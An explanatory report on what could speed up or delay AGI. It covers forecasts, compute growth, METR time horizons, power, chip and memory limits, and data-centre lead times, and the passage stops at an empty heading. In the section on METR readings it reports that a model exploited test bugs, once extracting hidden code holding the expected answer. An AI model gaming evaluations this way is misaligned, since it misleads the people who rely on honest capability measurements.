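# What could speed up or delay artificial general intelligence: computing hardware, quantum computers, new architectures, national rivalry, money and public consent

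## What sets the date of AGI, and how can a single factor move it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches skilled humans at most or all cognitive work. People disagree about how much work it must cover and how skilled the humans must be, and forecasts of its arrival range from "already here" to the second half of the century. Every forecast depends on assumptions about how fast AI will improve, and that pace depends on chips, money, research ideas and politics. A new kind of chip or a law against large data centres would move the date by changing the pace, or by providing or blocking something AGI requires.

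The choice of definition shifts the date by years. Metaculus, a website where volunteers post forecasts and earn points for accuracy, runs two questions on AGI. An early wording of the easier one, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, requires a single system that can pass for a human in conversation (a Turing test), score 90% on a test of commonsense reading, reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics part of the SAT, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play. A typical graduate could do all of this. The harder question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, requires a system that averages 90% across a wide range of expert subjects, solves 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt, and assembles a 1:8 scale model Ferrari from written instructions. Assembling the model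 tests robotics, which a definition based on cognitive work leaves out.

In late October 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus for the easier question was September 2027, and the middle half of the forecasts ran from September 2026 to November 2029. For the harder question, the median was November 2030, and the middle half ran from March 2028 to October 2036.

A stricter definition goes with a much later date. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, reports forecasts from AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good forecasting record. It defines AGI as a system that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance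 that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming it does arrive by then, the experts' median year was 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. The definition can't explain the whole gap between these dates and Metaculus's, because the institute asked different people, half a year earlier. Comparing the two Metaculus questions with each other better isolates the effect of the definition, and their dates are three years apart.

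Some people think AGI has already arrived. When OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president Greg Brockman suggested that in a couple of years people would date the creation of AGI to about that time. The organisers of ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzles on which Astra did extremely well, replied that a top score does not prove a system is AGI, as Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports.

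### What goes into AI progress

Four inputs matter most: compute, algorithms, data and researchers.

Compute is the computing power used to develop or run AI systems. Researchers measure the compute used to train a model in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Training compute grows when developers spend more and when each dollar buys more computing. According to 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, a review that the careers-advice non-profit updated in October 2026, spending on training grew about 2.5-fold a year, the processing power of chips grew 1.3-fold, and improvements in how well chips suit AI work added another 1.3-fold. Together, these multiply to a little over fourfold growth a year, and higher spending accounts for more than half of it on a logarithmic scale.

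Better algorithms let developers reach the same performance with less compute. According to 80,000 Hours, the compute needed falls tenfold every two years, or roughly threefold a year, though estimates vary.

Developers used to train models mainly on text from the internet, and for a while it looked as if they would run short of it. Reinforcement learning eased the shortage. A developer gives a model many problems with checkable answers, keeps the correct solutions, and trains the next model on them. This works very well in mathematics and programming, but less well in areas such as business strategy, where nobody can quickly tell a good answer from a bad one.

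Researchers find better algorithms, but each discovery tends to make the next one harder, so steady progress takes a growing workforce. OpenAI, for example, grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, so a shortage of chips slows progress on algorithms too.

### Scaling laws and effective compute

A scaling law is a regular relationship between the compute used to train a model and how well the model performs. Researchers had published such laws by 2020. The laws usually describe "loss", a measure of the model's prediction error. Each tenfold increase in compute brings a roughly equal fall in loss, until some floor. Scores on many practical tests have risen in a similar way. These patterns were observed in data, and no deeper theory guarantees them. They are also little help in predicting which skills will appear at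 which level of compute. Still, they are the reason developers feel able to spend billions on a training run before seeing the result.

Effective compute combines hardware and algorithms in one measure, physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a chosen start date. If developers use four times as much compute each year and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows twelvefold a year, which is the figure 80,000 Hours uses. On that trend, a developer could train a model with 300,000 times the effective compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, by around 2028. A factor of about 1,000 would come from more physical compute and a factor of 300 from better algorithms.

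### METR's time horizon

Effective compute measures the inputs to AI development, while the best-known measure of the resulting capability is the time horizon, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI model six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and METR also calculates an 80% horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The human times are also those of people new to a project, who need longer than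 someone familiar with it would.

The horizon was a few seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 and a few minutes for GPT-4. METR gives about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which draws on METR's data file, lists 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). By September 2026 the leading models had passed 16 hours. The series is rough because METR changed its tasks along the way. In January 2026 it re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks, mostly with modest changes (METR, 2026). Horizons are far shorter at 80% reliability. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026, reached 3 hours 6 minutes at that level, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

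METR first estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025. According to the writer Dror Poleg, its later fit puts the doubling time at about six months (188 days) over the whole series and a little over four months (129 days) since 2023.

METR calls readings above 16 hours unreliable with the task set behind these figures. The method estimates where a model's success curve crosses 50%, which requires tasks that the model often fails. When the model solves most of the tasks, the estimate depends on a handful of the longest ones. Even the reading for Opus 4.5, well below 16 hours, had a 95% confidence interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours. Cheating also makes readings less certain. In June, METR (2026) found that the reading for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how one treats runs in which the model exploited bugs in the test, in one case by extracting hidden code that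 contained the expected answer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), published in November, presents METR's revised evaluations, which include much longer tasks.

### Three ways a factor can act

Some factors give a one-time gain. If a new chip did ten times as much work per dollar, and chips then improved at the old rate, developers would jump ahead once and then progress at their earlier pace.

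Other factors change the growth rate. AI's help with AI research may already be doing this. According to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models had improved on certain tasks about twice as fast in 2026 as in earlier years, and researchers estimate that AI's growing role in research could account for about 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

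A factor can also be a missing requirement, without which AGI does not arrive. One candidate is continual learning, the ability to keep learning on the job as a human employee does. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued that AI cannot take over most jobs without it. 80,000 Hours says more training and a longer working memory might be enough instead.

For one-time gains a simple formula turns the size of the gain into time. It is plain arithmetic and comes from no published forecast. Suppose AGI needs R times today's effective compute, and effective compute grows by a factor g each year. The wait is then log(R) / log(g) years. A one-time gain divides R by the size of the gain, which shortens the wait by

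years saved = log(gain) / log(yearly growth of effective compute)

R has dropped out, so the time saved is the same whether AGI is near or far, as long as the gain comes soon enough to help.

If compute grows fivefold a year, the top of the recent range that 80,000 Hours gives, and efficiency grows threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold. A further tenfold gain then brings AGI forward by log(10) / log(15) = 0.85 years, or about ten months. (At twelvefold growth, it would be eleven months.) A doubling brings it forward by three months. Even a tenfold better chip saves little time because, with growth this fast, the industry would have made the same gain within a year anyway. By the same formula, if developers lost nine tenths of their effective compute overnight and growth then resumed at the old pace, AGI would come ten months later.

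A change in the growth rate behaves quite differently. Halve the rate and the remaining time doubles, however long it was. "Halve" here refers to the logarithm: growth falls from fifteenfold a year to about fourfold, the square root of fifteen. (A fall from fifteenfold to 7.5-fold would lengthen the wait by only a third.)

| Effective compute still needed | Wait at 15x a year | After a tenfold one-time gain | At half the growth rate |
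|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times today's | 2.6 years | 1.7 years | 5.1 years |
| 1,000,000 times today's | 5.1 years | 4.3 years | 10.2 years |

The two effects also interact, because a one-time gain saves more time when growth is slower. 80,000 Hours thinks compute could grow by only 50% a year from 2029. If efficiency still tripled each year, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year, and the same tenfold gain would save a year and a half.

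If AGI requires something besides compute that is still missing, the formula can't include it, because there is no number to enter. AGI arrives once there is enough compute and that requirement is met, so extra chips bring it sooner only if they move up the later of those two dates.

The weak point in all of this is the assumption that effective compute is what matters. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) provides some evidence for it from two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share training methods but differ in compute. If time horizons follow effective compute by a power law, plotting horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should give straight lines with the same slope. The results roughly fit this prediction. A single shared slope accounted for about 91% of the variation within the families, with some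 levelling off at the top. The researchers don't regard this as decisive, and they inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks.

Their model also shows where the formula is too simple. They assume that progress in algorithms depends on the compute available for experiments, and that ideas may get harder to find. A tenfold hardware gain would then speed up research as well as training. The whole curve would shift earlier by the time compute alone takes to grow tenfold, which at fivefold growth a year is about 17 months, rather than the ten months the formula gives. The benefit of a sudden advance in algorithms would partly fade, because it uses up ideas that researchers would have found a little later. The model leaves out the possibility that large numbers of AI systems doing research could drive progress without more compute. If they could, a one-time gain might change the pace of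 progress lastingly, and the formula would badly understate its effect.

The time horizon itself is also open to doubt, because most jobs are messier than METR's original tasks. The November update included work that calls for judgement, such as designing new AI evaluations, and METR's staff did not find a single AI-designed evaluation useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues from data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google that benchmarks greatly overstate the length of real research task that AI can handle. He also argues that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's curve predicts, though a few months at one company is thin evidence for a trend. If he is right,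 the date of AGI depends heavily on why models do worse on messy work. They may merely be behind, in which case more effective compute should close the gap some years later than the benchmarks suggest, or they may lack something that more compute will not supply.

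## How long can computing power keep growing, and what happens if it slows?

The compute used to train leading language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development. The world's stock of AI chips grows much more slowly, about 2.6-fold in the latest year measured. Training compute can grow faster than the stock for a while because a few laboratories take a growing share of the chips and train their models for longer. Both trends have limits, since a laboratory can't use more chips than exist and has little reason to spend three years training a model that newer methods will overtake before its release.

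After that, growth in computing power has to slow towards the rate at which the industry can build chips, data centres and power stations. Lasting slowdowns like this one delay AGI most.

### Power, chips, memory, data and delay

In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024), Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that a training run of about 2e29 FLOP (a 2 followed by 29 zeros) would be technically possible by 2030. GPT-4 took roughly 2e25, so the 2030 model would be ten thousand times larger, about the same jump as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They also worked out how large a run each physical limit would allow by itself. (A token, the unit in which they count data, is a word or a piece of a word.)

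| Limit | Supply by 2030 | Largest training run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 gigawatts | 1e28 to 3e29 |
| Power across linked sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2e28 to 2e30 |
| Chips, including packaging and memory | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 1e29 to 5e30 |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6e28 to 2e32 |
| Communication delay | – | 3e30 to 1e32 |

Sevilla and colleagues expected electricity to run short first. They started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which trained on 16,000 H100 chips. Each chip needs about 1,700 watts, including cooling and supporting equipment, so the cluster required 27 megawatts. A training run of 2e29 FLOP would be 5,000 times larger. More efficient chips would cut the power needed by a factor of four, 8-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic by a factor of two, and longer runs by a factor of three. The larger run would therefore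 need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts. All data centres in the United States consumed about 20 gigawatts at the time.

So far, power has held the industry back less than this ranking suggests. The same researchers projected that AI data centres in the United States would grow from about 3 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to about 30 in 2030. By late 2025, AI data centres worldwide had already reached 29.6 gigawatts, according to Stanford University's AI Index, which Business Today's *Hidden AI cost* summarises. About 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If power follows the same split, the American share was about 21 gigawatts, two thirds of the 2030 projection with more than four years to go.

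But a single training run needs its power in one place, or in a few places with very fast links between them. Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana, one of the largest sites in early 2026, had about 1.1 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that the record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If that pace held, the largest site would reach 6 gigawatts during 2028.

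Chips now look like the tighter limit. A factory, or "fab", makes the processor, and a packaging plant joins it to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply it with data. Fab capacity, packaging and memory can each run short, and in 2024 packaging and memory did. Sevilla and colleagues still thought that manufacturers' expansion plans would probably allow 100 million H100-equivalents for a single run by 2030, enough for 9e29 FLOP. At that ratio, a 2e29 FLOP run needs about 22 million. The whole world had perhaps 16 million in operation at the end of 2025.

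The supply of AI chips is growing fast enough to make that number plausible. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues report in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* that the world is on pace to have about 200 million of them by the end of 2028. A laboratory with 15% of those chips would have 30 million, enough for the run if it set aside most of them for several months.

Demand for tokens is apparently growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). High rents alone don't show which part of the supply chain is scarcest, and they could also come from a shortage of finished data centers.

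Memory bandwidth, the speed at which memory can deliver data, has kept up with the processing power of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that the total bandwidth shipped with these chips grew 4.0- to 4.5-fold a year. Arithmetic capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Shipment figures don't measure unmet demand, so memory may still be in short supply.

Data is the most uncertain limit. The indexed web holds about 500 trillion words of unique text, and Sevilla and colleagues thought images, video and audio might triple the usable supply. At the low end of their range, a lack of data would keep a training run below 2e29 FLOP. They expected AI-generated data to help, and reinforcement learning has since helped in subjects where a computer can check the answers. Their low estimate is still a concern in other subjects.

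Communication delay is the most distant limit on training runs. During training, a model processes a batch of examples, and the software adjusts the model based on its errors before the next batch begins. Within each batch, signals must pass through the model's layers one after another, and chips must wait for results from other chips. Extra chips don't remove these waits. Developers can put more examples in each batch, but beyond a "critical batch size" the model learns little from the extra examples. These delays therefore limit how much computing a run of a few months can usefully include. Even the low estimate of that limit is 15 times the 2e29 run, and faster links or a different network layout could raise it.

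According to Epoch AI, the largest training run with a public estimate is still that of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at about 5e26 FLOP. A run of 2e29 FLOP would be 400 times larger. The industry would reach that size in spring 2029 if training compute grew fivefold a year, in late 2029 if it grew fourfold, and in late 2031 if it grew only as fast as the world's stock of chips. Outsiders have had little data on the leading laboratories' training runs since early 2025, so they can't tell which of these growth rates the 2026 runs match.

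### How fast the world's stock of chips is growing

In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing roughly sixfold a year. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that it had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Some of the early surge could happen only once. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) explains that the industry was making close to 100 million graphics chips a year before ChatGPT, mostly for video games, and its factories could easily switch to AI chips. Increasing output now requires new equipment and eventually new factories.

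Growth in the total stock has slowed less. Epoch AI earlier put it at 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the stock grew 2.6-fold, which is about a fifth slower on a logarithmic scale. Quarterly sales show signs of further slowing, but Epoch AI does not find them statistically significant, and they may just reflect a lull before Nvidia's new Rubin chips reach the sales figures. By contrast, the computing power of the TPUs shipped by Google's supplier Broadcom doubled in a single quarter, to 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI.

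These figures count arithmetic operations, which only partly measure the capacity to run finished models. An AI agent working on a long task has to keep a lot of text in memory, so memory and the links between chips matter as much as arithmetic. Epoch built an index that estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each involves 262,000 tokens of stored text and about 1,000 new ones. By this measure, world capacity grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026 (90% range 4.2 to 5.1), the Russian technology site ixbt.com reports in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). The faster growth matters for AGI as well as for serving customers, because reinforcement learning requires a model to attempt enormous numbers of problems, and each attempt involves running the model.

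Much of that jump came from a single change of chip generation. Nvidia's GB300 has eight times the inference capacity of the older H200 on Epoch's index, while the next step, to the VR200, should multiply capacity by only about 2.2. The index also measures potential capacity, and when Epoch checked it against a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 delivered about half the predicted output.

### The laboratories' share

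A laboratory's computing power can grow faster than the world's chip stock as long as the laboratory can outbid other users. OpenAI had about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 400,000 a year later. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 OpenAI had 1.74 million, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million, and Anthropic had more than 1 million. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the two companies together used about 15–20% of the world's operational AI compute. The five best-equipped laboratories, which include those of Google, Meta and xAI, probably used less than half. Much of the rest went to other cloud customers, smaller developers, and systems like those that choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram.

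Epoch AI illustrates how quickly this room could run out. If OpenAI and Anthropic have 20% of the world's compute and quadruple theirs every year while the world total triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80% within five. If the world total instead grows 2.6-fold a year, as it did in the latest year, they would reach 80% in a little over three years, around the middle of 2029. From then on, their compute could grow only about as fast as the world's.

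Spending figures from November suggest that they are still on this path. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Because a dollar buys about 30% more computing each year, tripling spending in a year pays for roughly four times as much compute.

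The laboratories could avoid the slowdown if the whole industry grew faster. To sustain fourfold annual growth once the laboratories had no room left to outgrow the industry, the world would have to more than double its capital expenditure on AI every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers that feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically. In May it expected the largest cloud companies to raise their capital spending by about 70% in 2026. Spending has since grown much faster than that. Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft spent 118% more in the third quarter than a year before, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). Another few years of such growth would postpone the slowdown, if investors can pay for it. Computing power would keep growing even if spending stayed constant, because the world would still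 add chips every year and each generation of chips is better than the last.

### Longer lead times

In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025), Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argue that growth in computing power will slow even if funding is available. Nobody knows how much a thousandfold increase in compute would earn, so investors prefer to fund smaller increases and see the returns before paying for more. Each round of investment takes at least as long as the lead time, which is the time between deciding to build computing capacity and using it. Lead times lengthen with scale because larger projects need things that nobody keeps in stock.

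| What the laboratory has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | about 0 years |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 0.5 years |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Have a chip factory significantly upgraded | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Have a new leading-edge chip factory built | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

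Down the table, investment rises about 10,000-fold and the lead time grows by four to five years, or roughly a year for each tenfold increase in investment. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and the total was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, it would own a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Edelman and Ho account for longer lead times and put the date at around 2035. A trillion dollars is less than two tenfold increases from $15 billion, but the delay reaches five years because the waits accumulate from one round of investment to the next.

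Edelman and Ho offer several objections to their own argument. Investors might not have to wait for a product if better benchmarks, or scaling laws for economic value, let them predict the returns. Builders can also work faster, as Elon Musk's company xAI did when it completed its Colossus data centre in 122 days. A project of that size typically takes one to two years. A government could pay for everything at once, as in the Manhattan Project, and developers can apply for permits before they have the money. Edelman and Ho still expect a slowdown but are unsure of its size. Their closing caveat is that a tenfold increase might add only four months to the lead time "instead of 8 months", which is inconsistent with the year they use elsewhere. At four months, most of the five-year delay would disappear.

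The first year of evidence mostly goes against a quick slowdown. Epoch AI reports that Greg Brockman of OpenAI testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 spending. That is faster than the 2.2-fold growth in the original extrapolation. Epoch AI also reports that the largest data centres now go from empty land to operation in under two years, a time at or below the bottom of the range in the table.

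Computing power at the largest sites looks set to grow more slowly. Epoch AI calculates that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In its mid-2026 list of sites, xAI's Colossus 2 takes the record in July 2026 with the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s, and no site beats it until October 2027. Meta's Hyperion then holds the record from January 2028 with 3.7 million. Between July 2026 and January 2028, the record would double about every ten months. The list may be missing projects, since Epoch's database covers less than half of the world's AI compute, and a company in a hurry could still expand an existing site. But the 15-month gap between records is consistent with longer lead times.

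### From slower compute to later milestones

Whitfill and colleagues built their model to turn a slowdown in compute into a delay in AI's abilities. Call METR's time horizon Y, training compute C and algorithmic efficiency A, so that effective compute is A × C. They assume that the horizon depends on effective compute in some regular way:

Y = F(A × C)

They also assume that E, the compute spent on experiments, drives progress in algorithms:

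yearly growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β

The exponent λ measures how much extra experiments speed up research, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. If E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles down once the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, which happens when

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

At the current rate of compute growth, this takes only months. Growth rates are again measured on a logarithmic scale, so half of fourfold growth is twofold growth.

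Next, they assume that a laboratory divides its compute between training and experiments in steady proportions. C and E then grow at the same rate as its total compute, and effective compute grows (1 + λ/β) times as fast as that. From 2019 to 2025, both the time horizon and compute grew at roughly constant rates. In this model that implies that F is a power law, in which every doubling of effective compute multiplies the horizon by the same factor. With γ as the exponent of the power law, the result is

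growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Since γ, λ and β are constants, horizon growth is proportional to compute growth. If compute growth halves, the horizon takes twice as long to double. The effect is this large because slower compute growth slows the growth in experiments, which slows progress in algorithms.

The power law, with a single shared slope, fits the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models fairly well, with an R² (the fraction of variation it accounts for) of 0.906. Meta trained all sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the largest had too little data for their size and wasted some of their compute. This may explain the levelling-off among the largest models. Replacing each model's compute with the minimum that could have achieved the same training loss raised R² to 0.949.

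This adjusted fit gives γ of about 0.45. For λ/β, the paper cites an estimate of 0.95 for OpenAI. With compute growing fourfold each year, the formula predicts that the horizon doubles every 6.8 months, close to the seven months that METR measured for 2019–2025. The fit also implies that algorithms became about 3.5 times as efficient each year, near the usual estimate of three times, though the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 37 times.

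Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projections of its compute spending to 2030, as the press reported them in September 2025. In this scenario, compute grows at close to the old rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI would then reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability seven years later than on the old trend.

The leading models have passed a time horizon of 16 hours. A one-month horizon, or about 167 working hours, is log(167/16) / log(2) = 3.4 doublings away. At the recent pace of one doubling every four months, reaching it would take 14 months. If compute growth halved today, it would take 27 months.

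A later slowdown would delay a milestone this close much less. If compute growth halves only after a year, three of the doublings will already be complete, and the delay will be less than two months. A month-long 80% horizon is a harder milestone. Claude Mythos Preview's is roughly three hours, so reaching a month would take 5.8 more doublings, or 23 months at the same pace. A slowdown after one year would stretch that to 34 months, because more of the doublings would fall in the slow period.

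### How far to trust the model

The most important assumption is that research labour never limits progress, so the number and skill of researchers make no difference. This assumption also rules out a "software-only singularity", in which research by AI systems keeps speeding up without more compute.

In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add labour to the equation and give it two thirds of the weight in research. If OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year while compute growth halves, the growth of the time horizon falls by about 45% instead of 50%. The correction is small for human staff, whose numbers can't grow much faster, but AI researchers might multiply far more quickly. On the appendix's numbers, the research workforce would have to grow nearly sevenfold a year to cancel out a fall in compute growth from fourfold to twofold. A company that can copy its researchers might manage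 that, at least for a while, although the copies also need chips to run on. The calculation also assumes that extra researchers can make up for missing experiments, which they can't do if every new idea still needs a large test run.

The model relies on the time horizon and compute both growing at constant rates, but in METR's later fit the horizon has grown much faster since 2023. Compute growth did not speed up to match. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, close to its earlier pace. Something else must have improved, perhaps reinforcement learning methods or the help that AI gives its own developers. If that improvement can continue without more compute, a compute slowdown will delay progress less than the model predicts. But if reinforcement learning brought a one-time gain, the horizon's growth may return to its old pace even before compute slows.

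Falling returns to compute would make the delays longer. A curve in which the benefit of extra compute shrinks as compute grows fitted the data slightly better, with an R² of 0.972. It raised the forecast delay in reaching a one-week horizon at 50% reliability from two years to seven. However, 30 data points from two model families are hardly enough to establish which curve is right.

OpenAI's plans have also grown since the forecast. The company internally projects "low double-digit" gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025, Epoch AI reports. If that means 12 gigawatts, its power capacity will grow 2.5-fold a year, and its compute a little over threefold because newer chips do more per watt. The forecast already had compute growing at close to the old rate until 2028, so the larger plans barely change its shape. They mainly give OpenAI more compute when growth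 slows. If it then had twice as much as Whitfill and colleagues projected, and its compute doubled each year afterwards, the later milestones would come about a year sooner. Removing the rest of the delay would require fast growth to continue into the 2030s, when the laboratories may have no more chips to take over from others.

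## Could a new kind of conventional chip change the pace?

A better chip gets more computing out of the same money, factories and power supply. But ordinary chips improve every year too, so a new design has to beat the chips on the market when it goes on sale.

### How fast ordinary chips improve

Epoch AI estimates that between 2023 and 2025 the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year, with a 90% range of 36% to 66%. An older estimate of about 30% comes from Rahman (2024), *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year*, and still fits the longer run fairly well. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or 32% a year. The 49% figure covers only three years and depends heavily on one generation of chips. Performance per dollar rose just 6% a year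 until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

Energy efficiency improves at a similar pace. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that leading chips' performance per watt doubled about every two years.

These gains come partly from smaller transistors and partly from chip design. In 2017 Nvidia added circuits called Tensor Cores, which multiply small matrices (grids of numbers) in one go. The first version did 64 multiply-and-add steps per clock cycle, compared with one for a standard core, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026).

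Designers have also made chips faster by using less precise numbers. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's throughput, and common formats have gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4. Epoch AI sees little or no room to go further. That limit wouldn't directly slow the 49% trend, because the trend is measured by multiplying a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation, which leaves out the speed gained from lower precision.

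Stronger competition could make computing cheaper without any new technology, because part of a chip's price is profit. In Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e delivers 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, but the Google price is what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the Nvidia price includes Nvidia's large profit margin.

### Why memory often limits a chip

A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip must read the model's weights, the numbers set during training, from memory. An H100 can do about a quadrillion 16-bit operations a second and read about 3.3 trillion bytes a second. For a model with 20 billion weights of two bytes each, reading the weights takes 12 milliseconds, while the arithmetic, at about two operations per weight, takes 0.04 milliseconds. The processor is therefore idle more than 99% of the time.

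Operators reduce the waste by serving many users at once, since the chip can then read the weights once to produce a token for each user. But the chip also has to store and read the intermediate results of each user's conversation separately, and long conversations take up a lot of memory. In *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, Ma and Patterson (2026) distinguish writing a response from reading a prompt, in which the chip processes many tokens together and arithmetic is often the limit. Training resembles reading a prompt, but reinforcement learning also involves a lot of writing, so slow memory now holds back part of training too.

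Moving data also uses energy. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the energy needed to fetch 64 bits from off-chip memory as 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), compared with a few picojoules for one arithmetic operation. These are rough values for an old generation of chips, but the gap is several hundredfold, so fetching data would still use far more energy than arithmetic even if the values were quite inaccurate.

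The imbalance between arithmetic and memory has grown over the long run. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit performance of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took about 3.3 years to double. Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index has recently grown faster than raw arithmetic because it also accounts for memory and the links between chips. Blackwell chips improved all three. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* reports that by mid-2026 they supplied half of the world's peak arithmetic but about 73% of its capacity for running AI agents.

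Ma and Patterson propose several ways to improve memory without changing how chips do arithmetic. One is to stack flash memory, the kind that stores files in phones, as manufacturers now stack high-bandwidth memory. A flash stack would hold about 512 gigabytes instead of 48 and deliver data at the same overall speed. Flash takes longer to start each read, though, and wears out when rewritten often. It could hold the weights of a finished model, but it is poorly suited to training, which changes the weights at every step.

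### Wafer-scale chips

Chipmakers normally cut a silicon wafer into dozens of chips. The American company Cerebras leaves the wafer nearly whole and covers it with small processors. Each sits beside its own SRAM, a fast memory made of the same kind of transistors as the processor, so data barely has to travel. In May 2025 the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured Meta's Llama 4 Maverick producing more than 2,500 tokens a second for a single user on Cerebras hardware, about two and a half times its speed on Nvidia's Blackwell.

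The drawback is that SRAM takes up a lot of silicon. A Cerebras wafer holds 44 gigabytes, about half the memory attached to one H100, so a model with a trillion one-byte weights would need 23 wafers. Ma and Patterson note that language models soon outgrew the on-chip memory of Cerebras and Groq, which makes smaller SRAM chips, and that both companies had to add external memory.

Wafer-scale chips do ordinary digital arithmetic, so they can train models. Cerebras had trained language models with 13 billion weights by 2023. A much larger run would need many wafers with fast links between them. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* (Shafiq and Biewer, 2026) explains that the design depended on a custom process from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, whose capacity to make wafer-scale connections partly limits production. Even so, SRAM chips have become a serious option for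 running finished models. Nvidia paid $20 billion to license technology from Groq, which makes them.

### Analogue computing in memory

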